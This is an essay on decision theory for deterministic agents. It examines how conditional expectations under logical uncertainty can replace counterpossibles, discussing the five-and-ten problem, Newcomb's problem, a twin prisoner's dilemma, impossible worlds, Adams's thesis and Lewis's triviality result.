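# Conditional expectations under logical uncertainty as a replacement for counterpossibles

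## Why is it hard for a deterministic agent to ask what would happen if it acted otherwise?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. In most versions, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action, weighs the results by how probable and how good they are, and takes the action that comes out best. This becomes puzzling when the agent is a deterministic computer program, because its code already settles which action it will take. Supposing that it acts otherwise means supposing something that could not have been true.

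A counterfactual conditional has the form "if it were the case that p, it would be the case that q". Philosophers call it a counterpossible when p could not have been true, here for logical or mathematical reasons. Some philosophers try to determine which counterpossibles are true by describing impossible worlds. Another proposal replaces counterpossibles with conditional expectations. An agent that has not yet worked out its own output can hold some degree of belief in each output it might give, and compare the utility it expects given each.

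### A program inside a program

The agent's program outputs an action, A. A second program, the universe, contains the agent and outputs U, the utility the agent ends up with. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a very small universe that returns 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. If the agent's program outputs 10, anyone who has the code can run it, and the record of the run amounts to a proof that A = 10. Since a program has only one output, the same record refutes "A = 5", which is false in the way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false. Different weather or a different past would not have made it true, because a program that output 5 here would be a different program.

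A deterministic agent is part of the environment it reasons about, and it starts without a division between itself and the rest. A designer outside the universe can easily replace the agent with a different program and see what the universe returns. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, she has then already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, and making that division is most of the difficulty. If the environment also contains a copy of the agent, or a program that predicts it, the designer too has to decide how many parts of the universe to replace.

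The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, it cares only about money, and it knows its own code. It should take the $10, but its self-knowledge lets it construct bad arguments. *5 and 10*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives two of them. In the first, the agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5. In the second, the agent reasons that it will never take the $5, because $10 is worth more. "I take the $5" is therefore false, and since a false statement implies anything, taking the $5 implies an arbitrarily high utility.

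The second argument is odd because an agent that acts on it takes the $5, which falsifies the premise that it never would. The LessWrong entry adds that whether an algorithm can make this mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself. The exact versions, in which a proof about the agent's own choice misleads it, need more machinery. People seem to be immune. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd expectations about taking the $5 (she would have to be blind to do it), but Demski and Garrabrant observe that these do no harm, because the $5 still comes out worse. The worrying case is an agent that takes the $5, knows that it will, and has equally absurd expectations about the $10.

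The principle of explosion is a rule of classical logic that lets any conclusion follow from a false statement. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how this rule can lead a procedure to recommend the wrong action. The procedure has to identify the best action for a given program, where the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. It starts with the best outcome and looks, action by action, for a proof that if the program takes the action, that outcome follows. If it finds none, it moves down to the next outcome, and it recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. If the program consists of a single instruction to output Low, one can easily prove that it does not output Med. By explosion, one can then prove that if it outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. A procedure that checks Med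 before High will therefore recommend Med, even though Med leads to an outcome worth only 2.

Provable implication, then, cannot be the meaning of "what would happen if". Yet even logically impossible suppositions can seem to have definite consequences. Soares and Fallenstein mention the conjecture P = NP, roughly that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It seems right that if P = NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ.

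### Counterpossibles and impossible worlds

The standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, cannot draw the distinction. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) summarises the theory using the claim that if it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late. This conditional is true if the train is on time in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which it did not snow. But when the antecedent is impossible, there are no possible worlds in which it holds, so there are none in which it holds and the consequent fails, and the conditional is vacuously true. Logicians' usual example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who believed that he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. On the standard theory, it is true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle,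 sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and also true that they would not have.

Counting all counterpossibles as true is useless to an agent that has to choose. Suppose again that A = 10. Then "if A were 5, U would be 5" is true, and so are the versions where U would be 0 or a million. The action the agent does not take has every payoff at once, so the agent cannot rank it against any other. Baras (2020), in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, notes that one could instead count all counterpossibles as false, or as neither true nor false, but every payoff would still get the same verdict.

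Some philosophers, above all Timothy Williamson, seriously defend the view that counterpossibles, given what they mean, are all vacuously true. Berto and colleagues wrote their paper to answer him. The agent's difficulty does not depend on which view is correct. If Williamson is right, the agent can't compare actions by checking which counterpossibles are true, because they all are, so it needs something else to compare.

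If he is wrong, the usual remedy is to add impossible worlds. An impossible world is a way things could not be, and on the simplest construction it is a set of sentences, some of which cannot be true together. A counterpossible is then true when its consequent holds in the closest worlds, possible or not, where its antecedent holds. The Hobbes sentences can now differ in truth value, since the sick children presumably don't care in the closest worlds where he squares the circle in secret. To determine which counterpossibles are true, this approach needs a stock of impossible worlds and an account of which ones are closer to the actual world.

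The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) reviews arguments for worlds that obey no rule of inference except that whatever holds there holds there. Admitting such worlds easily supplies ones in which the agent takes the $5, but in one it receives $5 and in another it receives a million, so only closeness to the actual world can determine which is relevant. Some philosophers stipulate that every possible world is closer than every impossible one. This doesn't help, because when A = 10, all the worlds in which A = 5 are impossible, and the stipulation does not order them among themselves.

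Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno made one of the few detailed attempts to order impossible worlds by closeness. They treat a world as a maximal set of sentences, meaning that for every sentence, the set contains that sentence, its negation, or both. The closer of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that contradict the relevant background facts. If they tie, the closer is the one that preserves more of the implications we can know a priori. Baras proves that on this account, if the relevant background facts include anything that formally implies q, then "if p were so, q would be so" is true for every impossible p.

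The result causes serious trouble in the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes the $10, so it is a fact that U = 10. If that fact counts as relevant background, it comes out true that the agent would have received $10 if it had taken the $5. To avoid this, one must leave "U = 10" out of the background on the grounds that the payoff depends on the choice, but the agent was trying to find out what depends on its choice. This objection applies to one ordering, not to every possible one. Still, it would be surprising if a better ordering needed no prior judgement of the same sort, and an agent that has to calculate its choice needs that judgement written down as a rule. Soares and Fallenstein ask for the same missing rule in terms of programs: if an algorithm breaks the laws of logic to output something else, which laws does it break, and what happens to all the other algorithms?

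### Conditioning and intervening

Decision theorists have two older ways of evaluating an action, and neither mentions impossible worlds. Both start from credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Write P(X) for the agent's credence in X. The conditional probability of X given Y is

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y),

that is, the share of the agent's credence in Y that falls on cases where X is true as well. It has a value only when P(Y) is greater than 0.

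Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them. For each action a, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability given A = a, and adds up the products. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the utility they are expected to cause. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, the agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the arrows that lead into its own action, sets the action to a, and follows the effects forward, leaving everything the action does not cause unchanged.

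The two rules lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will take both.

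If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, then conditional on taking one box, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one box. CDT favours both, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Whatever credence q the agent gives to the million being there, it expects q × $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 more from taking both. Newcomblike problems are decisions like this one, where the payoff depends on something that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it.

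Soares and Fallenstein base their case against CDT on a Newcomblike problem in which two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. Its twin does the same, so each gets 1. The calculation includes cases where one twin cooperates and the other defects. CDT therefore still requires the agent to suppose something impossible, since two copies of the same program can't give different outputs here.

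Many philosophers accept that result and hold that defection is rational even against one's own copy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes CDT as probably the most popular rule of its kind. An EDT agent that is certain its twin will match it expects 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, so it cooperates. Its credences already link its action to its twin's, so nobody has to specify which parts of the world vary together.

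The same feature causes problems for EDT in other cases. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a perfect predictor who finds out whether a scandal is about to cost an agent $150 million. He sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million, and explains that he sends it only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying does not prevent one.

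Textbook probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that every logical truth has probability 1. A deterministic agent that meets this assumption and knows its own code and everything the code depends on gives probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to all others. The conditional probability of any outcome given an action it won't take is then 0/0, which is undefined. Allowing a small chance of a hardware fault makes the probability defined, but the result may be unreasonable. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, it should expect to be damaged and to pay a lot to be reset, so the best action may look worse than the poor one.

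Soares and Fallenstein therefore tentatively conclude that a satisfactory decision theory seems to need a method for evaluating counterpossibles. The method would change an algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs and update everything that depends on that output. They doubt whether the questions this raises are meaningful, and whether any satisfactory general method exists. Their examples show that two familiar rules go wrong, but they don't show that there are facts about what follows from an impossibility.

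They also mention another possible approach, based on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. No real reasoner is logically omniscient. One can know the laws of logic and a program's full source code without knowing its output, just as one can know how to compute the digits of π without knowing the billionth. An agent that is uncertain in this way about what its own code outputs can give "A = 5" and "A = 10" each a credence above zero, although one of them is a logical falsehood. The fraction that was 0/0 then has a value. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed. A serious candidate, logical induction, appeared the following year.

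## What does the agent compute instead of a counterpossible's truth value?

For each action a, the agent computes a conditional expectation, written E(U | A = a). This is the utility it expects given that its own program outputs a:

E(U | A = a) = Σ u × P(U = u | A = a), summed over every possible utility u.

It then takes the action with the highest conditional expectation. An agent that follows this rule is a conditioning agent. The formula is the one EDT uses, with two things made explicit. "A = a" is a mathematical claim about what a particular program outputs, not a description of how a machine moves. The agent also has credences about logical facts, including whether A = a.

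In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can read in the universe's code that U is 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10, even without knowing what A is. All the credence it gives to A = 5 therefore falls on cases where U = 5, so E(U | A = 5) is 5. By the same reasoning, E(U | A = 10) is 10, so the agent takes the $10 without having to decide whether "if A were 5, U would be 5" is true.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, writes the rule as the agent's source code, which outputs 5 if E(U | A = 5) is greater than E(U | A = 10), and 10 otherwise. A is the output of this same program, so the program has to refer to itself. It can do this by quining, a standard technique, mentioned by Soares and Fallenstein, for writing a program that contains a description of itself. The comparison uses only the agent's credences about A, which the agent can have before it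 knows what A is.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a similar program

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma once against a program similar to itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent can read both programs but has not worked out what either will output. Because the programs are similar, it thinks they will probably do the same thing.

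| Agent | Opponent | Agent's credence | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.45 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.05 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.05 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.45 | 1 |

The agent's credence that it will cooperate is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and so is its credence that it will defect. Its conditional expectations are

E(U | A = cooperate) = (0.45 × 3 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 2.7,

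E(U | A = defect) = (0.05 × 5 + 0.45 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.4.

The agent cooperates, but this depends on how likely it thinks the two outputs are to match. If it assigns probability m to a match whichever action it takes, it expects 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m from defecting, so it cooperates when m is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. The table uses m = 0.9. Soares and Fallenstein use the same figure when they reply to the complaint that nobody meets an exact copy of herself. They write that it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to match your action 90 per cent of the time.

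Both programs are deterministic, so only one row of the table is logically consistent. The other three are impossible, but the agent does not yet know which three. Its credences of 0.05 represent its doubt about whether the small differences between the two programs affect their outputs, rather than any randomness in the programs.

Once the agent cooperates, we know that the consistent row was one of the first two, so defecting could not have happened. The agent calculated the figure of 1.4 for defecting from the beliefs it held while it still considered both outputs possible, not by examining impossible worlds.

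A CDT agent given the same table chooses to defect, because it holds the opponent's probability of cooperating fixed at 0.5 and so expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a like-minded twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good evidence that the twin will cooperate but doesn't cause the twin to do so. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls the formula for conditional expected utility "widely agreed to be wrong", because it treats the agent's own action as news.

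Extending the credences to logical facts does not settle this dispute. Someone who thinks only the effects of an action count will reject the 2.7 figure, wherever the credences came from. The agent that receives the letter about the scandal still pays, at least if it has already taken the letter's arrival into account, because there is no scandal conditional on its program paying.

### Why a logically omniscient agent cannot follow the rule

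Suppose both programs in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate. A logically omniscient agent that knows their code assigns a credence of 1 to the first row of the table and 0 to the other rows. Its conditional expectation is therefore 3 for cooperating, but for defecting it is 0/0, which is undefined. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* accordingly states the formula only for propositions with a credence above zero.

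More evidence or faster hardware would not help this agent, because it already knows too much. It would avoid the problem if it were unsure which program it was running, because different programs output different actions. But then supposing that it defects would also give it evidence about which program it is, and that might change its expectations for reasons unrelated to the merits of defecting. Soares and Fallenstein consider making the agent uncertain about how it will act, and find the remedy partial and unsatisfactory.

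A conditioning agent is not logically omniscient, but it still follows much of the rest of probability theory. Its four credences add up to 1, and it conditions on an output as usual. It differs from the standard theory only in giving some credence to rows that the two programs' code and arithmetic together refute.

The agent can't entirely avoid this ignorance. If its program began by running a complete copy of itself, the copy would begin by running another, and none of them would ever reach a decision. So the agent can't learn its output in advance by running its own code to the end, though it may be able to learn it by a shorter route, such as a proof.

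Conditioning on the program's output also changes the cosmic-ray example, where the best action looked bad because it was a sign of damage. If radiation makes the hardware take the best action when the program outputs something else, "A = best" is still false. Conditioning on "A = best" therefore gives the agent no reason to expect that kind of damage. An agent that is almost certain of its output could still have other strange beliefs about the cases where it is wrong.

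The rule does not include a method for setting the credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including claims about what long-running computations output.

### Jeffrey's formula and Dai's program

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey proposed conditional expected utility as a measure of how good an act is. In the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, taking an option meant adopting a probability distribution over states of nature. Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker put the decision-maker's choices and the states of nature into a single space, where each point represents a particular choice together with a particular state of everything else. Choosing then means making a proposition true, and propositions about one's own acts have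 probabilities like any others.

In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey explains that these are the probabilities the agent has before it decides. They change as it deliberates, and the act it chooses ends up with a probability near 1. Such an agent is uncertain because it has not made up its mind. Jeffrey does not suppose that it can read a program from which its choice already follows.

According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest conditional expected utility is not always the one to choose. He qualified the theory by introducing ratifiable acts, which are, roughly, acts that are still optimal once you have chosen them.

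In *Decision* he takes another line, and argues that Newcomb problems are badly posed because they specify too many conditional probabilities. Let A be an act and B a state of nature. If P(B | A), P(B | not A) and P(A | B) are all given, they fix the odds on A at

P(A) / P(not A) = P(A | B) × P(B | not A) / (P(not A | B) × P(B | A)).

The same complaint applies to the prisoner's dilemma above. Let A be the agent's cooperation and B the opponent's. The three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the agent kept all three fixed, it could never become more confident that it would cooperate, so it could never finish deliberating.

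But the decision rule uses only the first two, the probabilities of what the opponent does given what the agent does. The third, the probability that the agent cooperates given that its opponent does, can change without affecting the result. If the agent becomes 99 per cent confident that it will cooperate while the first two stay the same, the third rises to about 0.999, and the conditional expectations are still 2.7 and 1.4. Jeffrey thought ordinary decisions worked like this. He even suggested that treating one thing as promoting another means keeping the probabilities of the second, given the first and given its absence, constant while the probability of the first varies. By that standard, an agent that kept the first two probabilities fixed would be treating its own output as promoting its opponent's. But the rule doesn't guarantee that they will stay fixed, because the agent may learn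 more logic as it deliberates.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), LessWrong contributor Wei Dai applied the idea of comparing outputs to an agent that knows its own program. Dai imagines an AI with source code S that receives an input X and has to choose an output Y. It can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be. If S returns Y, every program that calls S with X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that never call S but are logically related to it, such as one that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of that output. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that runs S.

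The AI is not logically omniscient, so it can't be certain what follows from each output. Dai therefore assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine". For each output Y, this produces a probability distribution P_Y over the ways in which the programs the AI cares about might run. If E stands for one such set of runs, the AI chooses the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over every E.

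The proposal became known as updateless decision theory because the agent does not explicitly update its beliefs on the input X. Dai did not explain how the subroutine would work. The post describes logical uncertainty as an open problem and the use of expected utility to handle it as a placeholder.

The post also uses P_Y where one might expect a conditional probability, so it is not explicit that the AI conditions on its output. But in the discussion under riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019), Dai describes the original theory as "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". Dai explains that logical uncertainty was needed to define what it means for an agent to condition on "I make this decision". One could treat "I" as a basic element in the agent's picture of the world, but Dai thought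 this would cause all kinds of problems. The alternative was to condition on the statement that a certain source code outputs a certain action, which requires the agent to be uncertain whether the statement is true.

### Proof search and graph surgery

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein's more complete formalization of Dai's theory was the proof search that can recommend Med to a program that always outputs Low. They remarked that a version for uncertain environments would instead evaluate each option conditional on the logical fact that the program outputs it. They did not present this as a solution, because they expected it to face the same zero-probability problem as EDT.

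Proof search fails there because a refuted output provably implies every payoff. Conditional probability does not behave this way. An agent with credence 0.01 in A = 5 must have credence of at least 0.99 in "either A is not 5, or U is a million", but its credence that U is a million given A = 5 can still be 0.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put forward in *Functional Decision Theory*, uses graph surgery. The agent has a graph with a node for the output of its decision algorithm. To evaluate an action *a*, it sets that node to *a* and follows the consequences through the graph. In the prisoner's dilemma, this favours cooperation only if the graph connects the node to the opponent's action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is hard to know where such connections belong when the opponent's program is in another programming language or only partly resembles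 the agent's. A conditioning agent needs no graph, but its credences must reflect the resemblance between the two programs.

In the discussion under riceissa's post, Nate Soares recalls that this difference was one reason Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory. Soares says he tried to make the paper's formal framework general enough to also allow conditioning, though that was not the paper's emphasis. Dai found conditioning simpler and knew of no compelling argument for the graphs. Dai acknowledged that conditioning had unresolved problems and supported work on the graphical approach, without being convinced that it would solve them.

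## What is gained and lost by doing without truth conditions?

An agent that uses conditional expectations can skip several questions that a theorist of impossible worlds has to answer, but it can't do everything people use counterpossibles for.

### What each approach has to supply

The largest gain is that no one has to specify an ordering of worlds. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* sorts the existing accounts of counterpossibles into three families. Similarity accounts extend the ordering of Stalnaker and Lewis to impossible worlds. Grounding accounts add mathematical facts to causal graphs as extra nodes. Counterconventional accounts, which Kocurek helped to develop, treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean, so supposing "A = 5" means considering interpretations that make the sentence true. In each family, someone still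 has to choose the ordering, the arrows or the reasonable reinterpretations. Kocurek thinks that arguably no ordering or graph works in every case, and suggests tailoring them to particular applications.

A conditioning agent doesn't need to order worlds by closeness, but its credences have to supply similar information. In the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program, the agent cooperated because it was 90 per cent confident that the two outputs would match. A semanticist would express the same resemblance by counting worlds where the outputs match as closer. The agent's credence has the advantage that it concerns an ordinary mathematical question, whether two programs give the same output, and the agent can look for evidence about that.

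Impossible worlds also need a logic. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (Torza, 2026) sets out a short argument that ordinary logic makes every counterpossible true. If p is impossible, then not-p is necessary. Assuming that a necessary truth would hold whatever were the case, not-p would be true if p were true. Trivially, p would be true too. But p and not-p together entail everything, so if p were true, everything would be. One can keep the assumption about necessity and block this conclusion by rejecting the principle of explosion, or by denying that whatever follows from the consequences of a supposition is also a consequence of it.

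If impossible worlds can break the laws of logic, credences about them may break the laws of probability. An agent that supposes "p and not-p" might assign credence 1 to both p and not-p, although the two credences should add up to 1. Kocurek responds by using one symbol for the agent's "not" and another for the theorist's. The agent's credences can then obey the probability axioms stated with the theorist's "not", even if the agent's "not" doesn't follow the usual laws of logic.

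Conditioning blocks the first step of Torza's derivation, which is that a necessary truth holds under every supposition. Suppose that A is in fact 10 and the agent's credence in A = 5 is 0.01. Then "A is not 5" is a necessary truth, but the agent's credence in it, given that A is 5, is 0. Because the agent doesn't accept the first step, it can keep explosion and the usual rules for "and" and "not".

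Both approaches can accommodate degrees. Conditional expectations come in degrees, and although truth values do not, an agent can be uncertain which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek's version of functional decision theory weights outcomes by probabilities of this kind. It is harder to say where those probabilities come from. Kocurek repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's point that researchers have methods for discovering what causes what, but none for discovering what depends on a mathematical fact.

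An ordering of worlds can be correct without providing a way to compute which counterpossibles are true. Given enough time, the logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues computes credences about logical sentences, and calculating a conditional expectation from those credences takes only arithmetic.

Experience can correct these expectations only to a limited extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes how Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet. Someone might bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card turns out to be a heart, the bet is called off. Likewise, if the agent takes the $10, every bet on what happens given A = 5 is called off, and the outcome doesn't show whether the agent's expectation was accurate. Semantic theories have no advantage here, since nobody observes an impossible world. Kocurek suggests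 that artificial agents might use machine learning to find the orderings that give them the most utility, but they too would learn only from the actions they took.

### Ramsey's test and Adams's thesis

Philosophers used conditional credences to assess ordinary conditionals long before anyone applied them to programs. In a passage published in 1931, Frank Ramsey described two people arguing about whether q will be true if p is, when neither knows whether p is true. They hypothetically add p to what they know and then argue about q. In Ramsey's words, they are "fixing their degree of belief in q given p". This procedure became known as the Ramsey test.

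Ramsey also noted that if p turns out false, the degrees of belief conditional on p are void. For someone already certain that p is false, the question "If p, will q?" means nothing, except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Counterpossibles usually belong to this last case. A philosopher who asks what would have happened if Hobbes had squared the circle knows that he didn't. A conditioning agent that is still deliberating is in doubt about its own output, so it is in Ramsey's ordinary case, where p is uncertain.

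Ernest Adams made the idea precise in 1965. According to Adams's thesis, the probability of a simple conditional is the conditional probability of its consequent given its antecedent:

P(if A, C) = P(C | A), provided that P(A) > 0.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die. The probability that it lands on six if it lands on an even number should be 1/3, which is P(six | even). Reading the conditional as "either it isn't even or it is a six" gives 2/3, which is too high. Adams doubted that a conditional with a false antecedent is either true or false. He thought that conditionals are reasonable to assert under certain conditions, and that conditional probability measures how reasonable they are to assert.

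Adams stipulated that a conditional has probability 1 when its antecedent A has P(A) = 0, so anyone certain that A is false assigns probability 1 to every conditional with that antecedent and can't rank them. McCloone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) note in *Counterpossibles in Science* that the psychologists' version of the view, the conditional probability hypothesis, raises an issue similar to vacuous truth. A logically uncertain agent avoids the problem as long as it gives each of its possible outputs some credence.

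Williamson has proposed a more recent relative of the Ramsey test, on which people assess a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and then judging its consequent. He thinks this habit misleads them about counterpossibles. Once people accept "if p were so, q would be", they reject "if p were so, q would not be", although on his view both are true. Torza (2026) replies that people don't always reject the second. When they suppose that a figure is a round square, they accept both that it is round and that it is square. He proposes that people refuse to accept inconsistent statements only when the supposition is itself consistent.

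A conditioning agent always follows the stricter rule, because P(not q | p) is 1 − P(q | p). This suits an agent comparing payoffs, which must not expect both $5 and $1 million from the same action. It couldn't reliably apply Torza's weaker rule anyway, since it does not yet know which of its possible outputs is the consistent one. But under the stricter rule it can't conclude anything about a round square, because it can see at once that there are none and so has zero credence in the supposition.

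### Lewis's triviality result

David Lewis proved in 1976 that, on modest assumptions, a conditional credence cannot be the agent's credence in any proposition. If it could, the agent would have its counterpossible back, as something true or false about which it was uncertain. Stalnaker had proposed such an identity in 1970, and Lewis had suggested it even earlier, in a passage from an abandoned 1969 textbook that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in a 2026 blog post.

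The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why. Let A be the claim that the agent cooperates and C the claim that its opponent does. Suppose that "if A, C" expresses a proposition X, and that anyone's credence in X must equal their credence in C given A. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X | C) × P(C) + P(X | not C) × P(not C).

Someone who learned C would have the credences P(· | C). The identity has to hold for those credences too, so P(X | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1. For someone who learned that C is false, P(X | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0. Substituting these values gives

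P(X) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).

In the table of credences for that game, P(C) is 0.5 and P(C | A) is 0.9, so the agent's credence in X would have to equal both numbers. The identity could hold only if the agent's action gave no evidence about its opponent's action, but the agent cooperates because its action does give such evidence.

The derivation assumes that X stays the same when credences change. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis acknowledges that his arguments do not apply to views on which the proposition varies with the speaker's beliefs. Alan Hájek found a difficulty for these views in 1989. Suppose there are three worlds, a, b and c, each with probability 1/3. The probability of a given "a or b" is 1/2, but every set of these worlds has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the conditional cannot express any of these sets. Bas van Fraassen avoided this problem by assigning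 probabilities to infinite sequences of worlds.

Other philosophers dispute how much the triviality results prove. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that they assume too strong a view of when a constraint on credences is rationally required, and so give no reason to reject Adams's thesis. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2023), in *Trivalent Conditionals*, recover Stalnaker's identity without triviality by using a third truth value. On de Finetti's version, a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false. Lewis keeps two truth values in the postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, where he holds that an indicative conditional is false only if its antecedent is true and its consequent false, while conditional probability determines how assertable it is.

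De Finetti's version and Lewis's each assign the same status to every conditional about an action the agent does not take, so neither helps the agent choose. Only the conditional probability distinguishes a payoff of $5 from a payoff of a million. The agent can use that probability directly, but it shouldn't call it a credence that a counterpossible is true.

### What the agent gives up

Berto and colleagues think it is common sense that some counterpossibles are true and others false. A conditioning agent can neither agree nor disagree, because it doesn't assign them truth values, but it can still use them to express its credences. *Tenable conditionals* says that on Adams's approach, conditionals look like statements of fact but serve to express probabilities under a supposition. "If I took the $5, I would get $5" would then convey the agent's credence that it gets $5, conditional on taking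 the $5.

That reading fails once the credence in the antecedent reaches zero. Someone who had seen a proof that P and NP differ could still accept that internet cryptography would fail if they were equal. But her credence in P = NP would be 0, so she would have no conditional credence to convey. An account that uses impossible worlds has a clear advantage here, provided someone can say which of those worlds are closest.

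Conditionals inside other conditionals cause more trouble, though some are easy to handle. To assess "if I cooperated, then if my opponent defected, I would get 0", the agent can condition on both suppositions at once. But "if my opponent would cooperate if I did, it must have read my code" requires the agent to suppose a conditional, and conditioning works only on propositions. Several theories extend Adams's thesis to some of these cases, with drawbacks. Vann McGee's theory allows the easy treatment of the first example but gives up modus ponens (inferring q from p and "if p, q") when q is itself a conditional. An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by asking instead whether the opponent's program returns "cooperate" when given a certain input, which is an ordinary mathematical question.

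Doing without truth conditions also limits what people can disagree about. Suppose two observers know both programs' code but cannot run either. One is 90 per cent confident that the outputs match, and expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. The other is 60 per cent confident, and expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. If the agent defects, there is no fact about what cooperating would have earned that could make either observer's expectation true or false. They can still argue about the evidence that the programs are similar, and one of them may have weighed it badly.

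For ordinary counterfactuals, an expert could supply a common standard. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, argues that one's probability for a counterfactual should equal the conditional credence one expects an expert to have. This expert reasons faultlessly and is always as well informed as anyone could be at the time. The standard fails for a deterministic program whose code is known. Such an expert would be logically omniscient, and so would have no conditional credence about outputs the program doesn't produce for observers to estimate.

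### Conditioning and imaging

There are two standard ways to suppose something. Conditioning discards the worlds where the supposition is false. Imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976, moves the credence of each of those worlds to the closest world where the supposition is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging with an example from Dorothy Edgington. In a stack of 100 straws, 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Someone draws a straw, and we want to know how likely it is to be shorter than 15 cm, supposing that it is longer than 10 cm. Conditioning keeps only the ten straws longer than 10 cm, and one of them is shorter than 15 cm, so the answer is 1/10. If closeness means similarity in length, imaging moves the credence in each 10 cm straw to the 11 cm straw, so the answer is 91/100.

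In the prisoner's dilemma, the result of imaging depends on what the closest worlds share with the original. They might share the opponent's action, or they might share whether the two programs match. The table gives the agent's credences on the supposition that it cooperates, and then the payoff it expects from each action.

| | Conditioning | Imaging, opponent's action fixed | Imaging, match or mismatch fixed |
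|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent cooperates | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Opponent defects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected from cooperating | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Expected from defecting | 1.4 | 3 | 1.4 |

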